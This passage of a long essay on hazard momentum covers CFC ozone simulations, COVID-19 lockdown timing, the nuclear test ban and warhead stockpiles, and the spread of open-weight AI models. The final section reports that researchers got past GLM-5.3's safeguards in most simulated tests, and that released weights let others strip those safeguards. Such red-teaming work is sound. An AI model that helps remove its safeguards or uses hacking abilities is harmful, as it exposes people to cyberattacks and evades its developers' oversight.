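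The two studies allow a rough test of how much the growth rate matters. Chlorine reached 9,000 parts per trillion in 2002 with growth near 7% and in about 2019 with growth of 3%, a difference of about seventeen years. The lead-time formula would predict a bigger gap, because in it the time to reach a given level is inversely proportional to the growth rate. A likely reason for the smaller gap is that emissions in 1974 already far exceeded the rate of removal, so chlorine would have risen quickly for some years even if emissions had stopped growing.

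For most of the simulation by Newman and colleagues, global ozone fell roughly in line with the rise in chlorine. The losses accelerated because chlorine rose ever faster, not because the ozone layer became more sensitive to it. In the tropical lower stratosphere, however, ozone declined slowly until the early 2050s and then collapsed almost to zero between 2052 and 2058.

The collapse began when air started rising faster through the tropical stratosphere as ozone disappeared elsewhere. Rising air cools, and once it was colder than about −73°C, the particle reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole began there too. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air cooled further, which sped up the reactions. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, had not expected the tropics to get cold enough for this, according to NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer*. A planner who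 extrapolated tropical ozone from the previous seventy years would not have predicted the collapse.

Stolarski also cautioned that "the quantities may not be absolutely correct". The model took its sea temperatures from other simulations that left out the extra warming from CFCs, so its oceans and lower atmosphere were too cold. But other models support the main result. A simpler NASA model also produced the tropical collapse. *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model* (Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh, 2012) found that ozone fell to 100 Dobson units or less at all latitudes around mid-century. In that model, the reactions on particles sped up the collapse, but it would have happened without them.

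The assumed 3% was below the actual rate of increase in the 1970s and 1980s, which *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* puts at 3.7% to 4% a year. It is a much stronger assumption that growth would stay at 3% until 2065, because production would then be almost fifteen times its 1974 level.

In a later study, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Young, Harper and colleagues combined models of ozone, climate, ultraviolet damage to plants and the carbon cycle. They too assumed that CFC use would have kept rising by 3% a year, according to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology. Without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. The range reflects uncertainty about how strongly ultraviolet light stunts plants. The missing carbon would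 have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and warmed the world by another 0.5 to 1.0°C. Including the greenhouse effect of the CFCs themselves, the additional warming would have been about 2.5°C, according to Lancaster University, where Young works.

### Years gained by acting early

The growth rate also determines how much early action helps. CFCs and most other ozone-depleting substances are strong greenhouse gases, so cutting them slowed the growth of total radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance since 1750, measured in watts per square metre. Velders and colleagues expressed this benefit as a delay, the number of years carbon dioxide would need to add as much forcing as the avoided gases would have added by 2010.

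In one scenario, there is no warning in 1974, and production of the two main CFCs grows by 3% to 7% a year from 1975. In another, the world heeds the warning but never adopts the Montreal Protocol, and production grows by 2% to 3% a year from 1987.

| What is missing | Assumed growth | Forcing from ozone-depleting substances in 2010 (watts per square metre) | Years gained in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
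| Nothing (the real world) | – | 0.32 | – |
| The 1974 warning and everything that followed | 3% a year | 0.8 | 13–18 |
| The 1974 warning and everything that followed | 7% a year | 1.6 | 31–45 |
| The Montreal Protocol only | 2–3% a year | 0.60–0.65 | 7–12 |

A simple calculation reproduces the upper end of the estimates. Forcing from carbon dioxide was rising by about 0.03 watts per square metre a year in the 2000s. At 3% growth, the avoided forcing is 0.48 watts per square metre (0.8 minus 0.32), which carbon dioxide would take about 17 years to add. At 7% growth, the avoided forcing is 1.28, which would take about 45 years.

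More than doubling the growth rate therefore multiplies the years gained by about two and a half. Nobody can observe what the growth rate would have been without the early warning, so the warning's value is uncertain by at least that factor. Velders and colleagues consider the estimate for the protocol alone more reliable, because it covers a shorter period and assumes growth typical of mature markets.

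These years measure climate forcing and don't directly measure the recovery of ozone. The same avoided forcing would equal more years if carbon dioxide were rising more slowly. A later study found that the protocol has postponed the Arctic Ocean's first ice-free summer by as much as 15 years, according to Evarts (2023) in *Montreal Protocol Is Delaying First Ice-Free Arctic Summer*.

For ozone, Willi and colleagues asked what would have happened if the whole world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, using mainly substitutes and practices that were feasible at the time. In their scenario, CFC use in spray cans fell by 97% at once, makers of insulating foam halved their use, and better servicing reduced leaks from refrigerators and air conditioners. Any remaining demand continued until the actual phase-out.

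Acting in 1975 would have lowered the peak of EESC by about 20% in the middle latitudes and 30% over the poles, but it would hardly have changed the date of the peak, because the gases last so long in equipment and in the air. EESC would have returned to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner in the middle latitudes, and the ozone hole would have closed about 25 years sooner. Each year of delay between 1975 and 1987 therefore set recovery back by roughly two years, even though CFC production was growing quite slowly for much of that time. Delay in acting on a persistent hazard postpones recovery by more than the delay itself, because the additional stock also takes time to clear.

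The results also give a value for m. The lower mid-latitude peak would have roughly equalled the actual 1987 level, so the actual level rose by about a quarter after governments signed the treaty that year. Even the faster response would have come too late to prevent the ozone hole, because polar EESC would still have risen to about its level in 1985, the year scientists announced the hole's discovery.

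The simulations without a treaty remove all controls, so they cannot show how much damage a late or weak treaty would have allowed. Newman and colleagues charted the chlorine levels that the original 1987 limits would have allowed, but did not simulate the resulting ozone loss. Vyawahare reports in *Saving the Ozone Layer Prevented Even More Intense Global Warming* that Young and colleagues suggested using ozone to study the "delay or dilution" of a global policy. A simulation that moved the treaty to 1997, or kept its cuts at 50%, would measure the effects of delay or dilution more directly than one with no treaty.

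### COVID-19, a hazard that doubled within days

Epidemics show the harm done by delay at much faster growth rates. In 2020, epidemiologists at Columbia University modelled the spread of COVID-19 through 3,142 US counties. They used reported cases, deaths and movement data to estimate how easily the virus spread each day from 15 March to 3 May, as people began to keep their distance. They then reran the model with the same sequence of changes in transmission starting one or two weeks earlier.

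Starting one week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 deaths by 3 May, or 54% of those reported (95% interval 44% to 64%). Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 58,000, or 89%. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimated that acting a week earlier in England would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

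If cases double at a steady rate, each week of delay multiplies them by the same factor, so the doubling time can be calculated from the share of cases avoided by acting earlier. The last column of the table gives the doubling time implied by each two-week result.

| Place | Reported cases avoided by acting one week earlier | Reported cases avoided by acting two weeks earlier | Implied doubling time |
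|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 89% | 4.4 days |
| New York metropolitan area | 83% | 97.5% | 2.6 days |
| England | 74% | 93% | 3.6 days |

At these doubling times, acting one week earlier would have avoided an estimated 84% of cases in New York and 74% in England, almost exactly what the simulations found. The same calculation gives 67% for the whole United States, well above the simulated 57%. A single growth rate describes one city's outbreak much better than thousands of local outbreaks that started at different times. For comparison, a week's delay adds less than 0.1% to a hazard that grows by 3% a year.

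The Columbia team also simulated what would happen if every county relaxed its measures on 4 May. The virus began spreading faster, but reported cases kept falling for almost two weeks because people take time to develop symptoms and get a test result. Officials who relied on the case count would have thought the relaxation was working. In the simulation, waiting one more week to restore the measures caused about 32,000 additional deaths by 1 July.

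The model behind these estimates treats all the measures as a single package, so it cannot show whether closing schools or banning gatherings mattered more, and its results apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas, as a Johns Hopkins review pointed out. The count also stops on 3 May. People who escaped infection in spring could still catch the virus later, so earlier action would have postponed some of these deaths and prevented others. Postponement was still valuable if it gave hospitals time to prepare and researchers time to develop treatments and vaccines.

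### Would people have reacted anyway?

All the simulations without a treaty assume, implausibly, that people would have watched the ozone layer disappear and gone on making more CFCs. In the simulated 2065, five minutes in the sun is enough to burn someone in Washington. Governments would surely have acted long before then. According to Advanced Science News, Young hopes that humanity would never have reached the simulated world. Velders and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have restricted these gases to protect the climate, even without the ozone warning.

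The objection is right about the end of the century. Nobody should credit the Montreal Protocol with saving two-thirds of the world's ozone, because the realistic alternative was a later treaty. The simulations are more useful for estimating how much ozone would be left at a given level of chlorine. Newman and colleagues present theirs partly in this way, since nobody can know how high the level would have gone. Readers can choose the year they think governments would have agreed to a treaty and see how much damage the simulations show by then.

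A late reaction would also have been slow to help. If governments had waited until 2020, when simulated ozone loss reached 17%, and then ended all emissions overnight, EESC would have stood at about 11,500 parts per trillion, of which about 1,200 is natural. In the one-box model, it would take about 60 years to fall to 4,300, the highest level in the real world, if all the excess lasted as long as CFC-11, and about 120 years if it lasted as long as CFC-12. These figures are approximate, because shorter-lived gases would speed up the decline and leaking banks would slow it. But even if all emissions had ended in 2020, people would have lived for at least several decades with worse ozone loss than anyone has yet experienced.

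The objection is weaker for estimates for earlier dates, because they leave less time for policy to change. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* used the weather of past decades to estimate that, without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

People's reactions complicate the epidemic models too. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* simulated the country's 2021 epidemic as if people had taken no precautions of their own. It warns that the exact results should be treated with great caution, because the simulation kept official measures at their real strength and timing even though infections followed a completely different course. In reality, officials tightened the rules when hospitals filled up.

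The same difficulty affects simulations of earlier action. The US model assumes that Americans would have changed their behaviour as much on 8 March as they did on 15 March, when the news was reporting more deaths. Willi and colleagues assume that every country would have given up CFC spray cans in 1975, ten years before anyone reported an ozone hole. Visible harm persuades people to act, and there would have been less of it at these earlier dates, so some of the simulated benefits were technically possible but not politically feasible.

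## Nuclear weapons: what test limits left growing

The Montreal Protocol restricted production of the gases that were damaging the ozone layer. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted nuclear explosions but not the production of warheads. Fallout dropped within a few years, but the world's stock of warheads eventually rose from about 34,000 to about 70,000.

### What the treaty forbade

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it came into force on 10 October. In Article I, each party promised not to set off a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water (Hansard, 1963). Underground explosions remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible.

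The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on inspections. Aircraft could detect an atmospheric test by collecting its debris far outside Soviet territory, but the seismographs of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

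No article of the 1963 test ban treaty limited how many warheads a country could make, store or deploy. In the preamble to the official American copy, *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere*, the three governments call general disarmament their principal aim and look forward to an agreement that "would put an end to the armaments race". The treaty did not achieve that aim, but it mostly succeeded in stopping the tests that Article I banned. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that France and China did not sign. They were the main exceptions, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

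### How fallout left the air

A hydrogen bomb that explodes in the atmosphere lifts much of its debris into the stratosphere. Fine particles carrying strontium-90, a radioactive metal, sink into the lower atmosphere over a year or two, and rain then washes them out within weeks. The body treats strontium like calcium, so children took it in with milk and stored it in their bones and teeth.

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has compiled measurements of how much strontium-90 fell on the northern hemisphere each year. The amounts are given in petabecquerels, each equal to a million billion radioactive decays per second.

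| Year | Strontium-90 deposited in the northern hemisphere (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|
| 1959 | about 39 |
| 1960 | about 10 |
| 1962 | about 53 |
| 1963 | about 97 |
| 1964 | about 61 |
| 1965 | about 29 |
| 1966 | about 12 |
| 1967 | about 6 |

After 1963 the amount fell by half each year on average. In the one-box model used earlier for CFCs, that rate means a lifetime in the air of about a year and a half, compared with 52 years for CFC-11.

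This decline followed a halt in testing that came before the treaty. The last American and Soviet explosions in the atmosphere took place in the final two months of 1962, before serious negotiation of the treaty began. The three governments had also suspended testing from late 1958 until 1961, and deposition fell by three-quarters in 1960 but rose again when tests resumed. The treaty added a lasting commitment not to start again.

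Carbon-14 stayed in the air much longer. Neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon, which combined with oxygen to form carbon dioxide. Rain does not wash out carbon dioxide as it does particles, so the carbon-14 left the air only as oceans and plants absorbed it. By 1963–64 the tests had nearly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air. The excess then halved about every eleven years, and roughly a quarter remained in 1986. The excess had disappeared by the early 2020s, partly because burning coal and oil had diluted the carbon-14 with carbon dioxide that contains none.

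Both substances persisted after they left the air. Strontium-90 in the soil decays with a half-life of about 29 years, so over a fifth of what fell in 1963 is still there. But people's exposure declined quickly. The UN committee estimates that the average annual dose from tests peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, a twentieth of the natural background, and has since fallen by more than 90%.

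### Two histories inside one total

Unless the text names another source, all stockpile figures from 1945 to 2000 in this account come from a yearly table by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reproduces the table as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Britain, France and China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
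| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | 280 | 33,977 |
| 1967 | 31,233 | 8,339 | 331 | 39,903 |
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | 420 | 42,810 |
| 1978 | 24,826 | 25,393 | 805 | 51,024 |
| 1985 | 24,237 | 39,197 | 1,085 | 64,519 |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 1,080 | 70,481 |
| 1990 | 21,004 | 37,000 | 1,235 | 59,239 |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 21,000 | 1,055 | 32,632 |

The total number of warheads rose by 36,504 between 1963, the year of the treaty, and 1986. The Soviet Union added 40,762 and the three smaller nuclear powers added 800, while the American stockpile fell by 5,058. It had peaked in 1966 at 32,040, only 9% above its 1963 level.

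American growth was already slowing before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused the slowdown. The arsenal gained nearly 5,000 warheads in 1960, about 3,300 in 1962, 2,100 in 1963 and 900 in 1965, but only 58 in 1966. For the rest of the 1960s, American retirements roughly cancelled Soviet production, and the world total in 1970 was slightly lower than in 1966. Soviet production was still speeding up, from about 1,000 additional warheads a year in the mid-1960s to more than 2,000 in the late 1970s, though an observer who looked only at the world total in 1970 could have concluded that the arms race was over.

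Stockpile totals also don't show how many warheads the factories were making. Kristensen and Norris (2013) report in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the United States has built more than 66,500 warheads since 1945, over twice as many as it ever held at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, American factories kept replacing old warheads with new ones even as the country's total fell.

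All these numbers are estimates, and the Soviet ones are the least reliable. In the table, Soviet warheads increase by 5,803 in 1986, more than three times the previous year's rise, and the figures after that are all round thousands. The jump looks more like a change in estimation method than a year of record production. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) also puts the Soviet peak in 1986, at just over 40,700. Using the table's 1985 figures as the peak instead reduces the rise in the world total after the treaty from 107% to 90%.

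American figures are more certain because the government has published its own. The official maximum, quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (Tsui, 2000), is 31,255 warheads in fiscal year 1967. The table's maximum is 32,040, a year earlier, which is less than 3% higher. Data series also differ in how they count warheads that have been retired but not yet dismantled. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) leaves them out of each country's figure but includes them in the world total, so the country figures add up to less than the world total.

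### Why production continued

Some of the growth after 1963 came from orders that the United States had already placed. The first silo-based Minuteman missiles went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the force reached its planned thousand in April 1967. But the whole American increase after the treaty was 2,581 warheads, about 7% of the world's net growth to 1986. Production already under way explains why the American stockpile peaked in 1966 rather than 1963, but it explains little of the doubling in the world stockpile.

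Most of that growth had to do with the Soviet Union's response to being far behind. In 1963 the United States had seven times as many warheads, and the Cuban missile crisis had just ended with a Soviet retreat. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead during the build-up at six to ten years. A government trying to catch up from that far behind will build for a long time even if its rival stops.

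Catching up with the United States does not fully explain the Soviet buildup either. The Soviet total passed the American one in 1978 and then grew by at least another 14,000 weapons. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets built whether the Americans were building or cutting.

The American cuts fell mostly on short-range and air-defence weapons. Strategic warheads were those on long-range missiles and bombers that could reach the other side's homeland, and at the start of 1979 the Pentagon still counted 9,200 American to 5,000 Soviet. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider both figures too low, but the American lead was real. Soviet planners could therefore see themselves as behind in the weapons that mattered most to them, while American officials saw the Soviet build-up as unprovoked. The Soviet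 Union also faced nuclear-armed opponents in Europe and China, and its weapons industry had its own interest in continuing the build-up.

Underground testing let weapons designers keep developing new warheads. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country keep its weapons laboratories and an extensive programme of underground tests. President Kennedy accepted, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The superpowers then conducted well over a thousand underground tests. Norris and Cochran date the first production of three new warheads for American land-based missiles to 1970, 1979 and 1986. Each had a yield between 170 and 335 kilotons, ten to twenty times that of the Hiroshima bomb but small enough to test in a deep shaft.

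### Launcher limits and multiple warheads

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit their long-range nuclear forces. The agreement, reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of silos for land-based missiles and launch tubes on submarines for five years, at roughly the number already built or under construction. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement didn't cover bombers or limit the number of warheads a missile could carry.

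That number was already rising. From August 1970 the United States deployed the Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads, each aimed at a different target. These were called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). By July 1975, 550 of these missiles had replaced single-warhead missiles in silos, adding 1,100 warheads without increasing the number of launchers.

Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more. At full deployment there were 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s. In their most heavily loaded versions, the SS-18 carried ten warheads, the SS-19 six and the SS-17 four, so these 818 missiles had room for 5,840 warheads. Norris and Cochran think it unlikely that every missile carried its maximum, although their totals assume that most did. They estimate that Soviet strategic warheads rose fourfold under a limit on launchers, from 2,550 in 1972 to 10,212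 in 1986.

Negotiators counted launchers partly because satellites can photograph silos, whereas counting the warheads on a missile requires an on-site inspector. The United States also had a lead in MIRVs that it did not want to give up. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

The gap in SALT I explains only part of the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union added about 30,500 warheads between 1972 and 1986, only a quarter of them strategic. The rest were mostly for short-range missiles, aircraft, ships and air defence, which no agreement of the time covered. A limit on warheads per missile would not have prevented most of that growth. The estimates for these shorter-range weapons are also the least reliable.

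### What turned the curve

The world total of nuclear warheads began to fall after 1986, before any treaty required it. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. The Soviet economy could hardly support the military, and he believed that more warheads did not make the country safer. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which cut long-range forces and limited the warheads attributed to them, followed in July 1991. That autumn George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty.

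START I did not enter into force until December 1994. By then the American stockpile had fallen from 21,004 warheads to 12,555 in four years, and the world total was 39% below its peak. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads, and have not covered short-range or stored weapons. Vaynman and Williams give more credit to the treaties, and to American programmes that paid for dismantling weapons in the former Soviet Union.

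The order of events suggests that politics was the first cause of the cuts in nuclear arsenals. After the Cold War ended, the people who controlled large arsenals no longer saw a point in them. Treaties then made the cuts visible and harder to reverse, and each government could cut further because inspectors were checking the other.

### Whether "momentum" is the right word

Fallout fits the definition of hazard momentum because strontium-90 kept falling from the stratosphere for several years after the tests stopped, and nobody could make it fall faster.

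Warheads fit the pattern of a hazard that keeps growing after action begins only if signing the treaty counts as action against warheads, and Article I gives little reason to think so. The treaty did not limit the production of new warheads, which is the tap in the bathtub comparison. In the lead-time formula, the 23 years of growth therefore belong to the response lag L, not to m, the growth that follows it. Treating the doubling as m would suggest that arsenals tend to double after governments start limiting them, and the record contains no case of that.

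When governments decided to hold fewer warheads, the count fell promptly. The American total dropped by a sixth between 1966 and 1970, and the Soviet total began falling the year after its peak. By contrast, Antarctic chlorine and bromine kept rising for thirteen years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A warhead stockpile has almost no tendency to grow on its own, although dismantling retired weapons is slow and the knowledge of how to build them remains.

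A weapons programme can continue after the case for it weakens. A main argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A treaty signed alongside the SALT I freeze limited those defences to two small sites in each country, which removed much of that argument. The United States still completed its planned force of 550 Minuteman III missiles, which carried MIRVs, three years later. By then the designers had finished their work, Congress had paid for the missiles and the air force had built its plans around them. The United States could have stopped the programme at any point, but each of these commitments gave somebody a reason to continue.

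### Did the test ban slow anything?

The treaty may have prevented weapons that would otherwise exist. The largest bombs are practically impossible to test underground. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons in the air in October 1961. The biggest American underground test, ten years later, was under 5 megatons. Engineers also could no longer study how a nuclear burst high in the atmosphere affected radar and incoming missiles, which mattered for missile defence.

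The combined explosive power of the US arsenal fell by two-thirds between 1963 and 1986, from 15,977 to 5,415 megatons, according to Norris and Cochran. But it had already peaked in 1960, at 20,491 megatons, and halved within the following year as the air force retired its heaviest bombs. More accurate missiles later made very large warheads unnecessary. The treaty may have reinforced the trend towards smaller weapons, but other causes were enough to produce it.

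There is a stronger case that the 1963 test ban treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Kennedy feared that year that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them in the 1970s, and nine do today. More than a hundred countries signed the treaty, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. A signatory that wanted to test its first bomb had to dig a deep shaft and contain the debris. This cost more than exploding the bomb on a tower, and its scientists learned less. The treaty also showed that the superpowers could negotiate, and five years later they completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up the right to build nuclear weapons.

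Still, the test ban was a modest obstacle. India tested a device underground in 1974, and Pakistan did so in 1998. South Africa built six bombs without fully testing any of them. The countries that abstained also had other reasons, such as American protection, the cost and, later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Researchers can simulate what would have happened to the ozone layer without a treaty, because the chemistry of chlorine is known and does not depend on political decisions. No comparable model can show whether Brazil would have built a bomb without the test ban. The ban probably delayed some programmes and shaped others, but the size of that effect is unknown.

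### Warhead counts and the risk of war

The probability of nuclear war depends more on crises, on how quickly leaders must decide and on whether their warning systems work than on the number of warheads. Doubling an arsenal therefore does not double the chance that it will be used. The most dangerous moment of the Cold War was probably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the world had about 31,000 warheads. That was fewer than half as many as at the peak in 1986, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving.

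The incentive to strike first also depends on how warheads are distributed among missiles. A silo missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one or two attacking warheads can destroy all ten. Each side therefore has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. Ten single-warhead missiles carry as many warheads but create much less pressure to fire first.

A smaller total does not mean proportionately less destruction in a war, since even a few hundred warheads could kill tens of millions of people. But "hazard" here means only what states have built and could use, and the warhead count is still a useful measure of that.

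### The arsenals in 2026

Nine countries had roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. Some 2,100 were on high alert.

| Country | Usable warheads | Including retired warheads | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
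| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | rising |
| France | 290 | 370 | stable, but the president has ordered an increase |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | stable, with a higher ceiling of 260 |
| India | 190 | 190 | rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | rising |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | rising |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The number of usable warheads reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has since risen by 473, or about 5%, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects the total to start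 rising too, because dismantlement is slowing and deployment is accelerating.

These sources are less independent than they appear, because Kristensen and Korda also produce the estimates for SIPRI and contribute to the Ban Monitor. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) shows usable warheads increasing by about 130 in a year, but part of the Russian rise comes from a reassessment of existing forces rather than new weapons. The Chinese expansion is better established, because the new silos are visible in satellite images. China had around 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. If it passes 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon has predicted, it will still have about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States.

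New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The treaty's official data exchanges have also ended, so outside estimates will become less certain just as the numbers may start to change. SIPRI expects that any early increase would come largely from putting more warheads on existing missiles, which SALT I had also allowed.

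Trump wants a new agreement to include China. Chinese leaders have less reason to accept a ceiling while their arsenal is so much smaller, as Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but announced no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and said that would be hard to do. American officials have accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and the two governments have discussed the allegation quietly this year.

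Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes that the three countries, together with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. The freeze would cover long-range missiles and bombers, and each government would also promise not to add warheads to the ones it already has.

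## How released AI capabilities spread and improve

Anyone can copy an open-weight AI model by downloading it, whereas each new nuclear warhead has to be built. The capability can therefore keep spreading after the original developer stops working on the model. Meanwhile, other developers build equally capable models, better methods and chips lower the cost of doing so, and further training makes existing models more capable.

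### Copies that nobody can recall

An AI model is mostly a file of parameters, or weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the file on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet. The provider can watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model.

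A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Other people can copy the file, share it, remove its safeguards and run it on machines that nobody monitors. Deleting the original download page doesn't remove the copies, and a file doesn't break down with age as a CFC molecule eventually does. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for such abilities.

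Developers can still choose when to publish. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got past the controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. None of those techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tried. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which sells no models, also found that the safeguards on earlier open-weight models barely hindered its tests.

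Permanence is also one reason people want open weights. A hospital or a laboratory can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and rely on it staying the same. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2, the previous version, weeks after its release, partly because no provider could change it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

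Most users leave an old model because a better one has appeared, so the capability available to them goes up. An old model does become less dangerous once engineers have repaired the software flaws it can find. It is then of little use against updated software, though it still works against systems that nobody maintains.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

To measure how quickly other developers catch up, analysts need to compare models tested on different benchmarks, or standard tests. No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, because it stops being informative once every new model scores near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*.

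Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from school examinations, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone.

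The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two. A model at 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one at 150, but a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was new, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

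The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that models without this ability had been gaining about 6 points a year. If the old relation between score and task length still held, 14 points a year would mean that task length doubled about every four months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, when the earlier trend line had pointed to about 168.

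Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates their scores on the index. A specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field. All scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds data.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and counted the days since.

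"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. The analysts recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Six months is therefore probably the better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to become as good.

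An October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The newer figure covers a period of just five months, so the increase is only weak evidence that the lead of closed models is growing. An earlier AISI report, based on outside data, concluded that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

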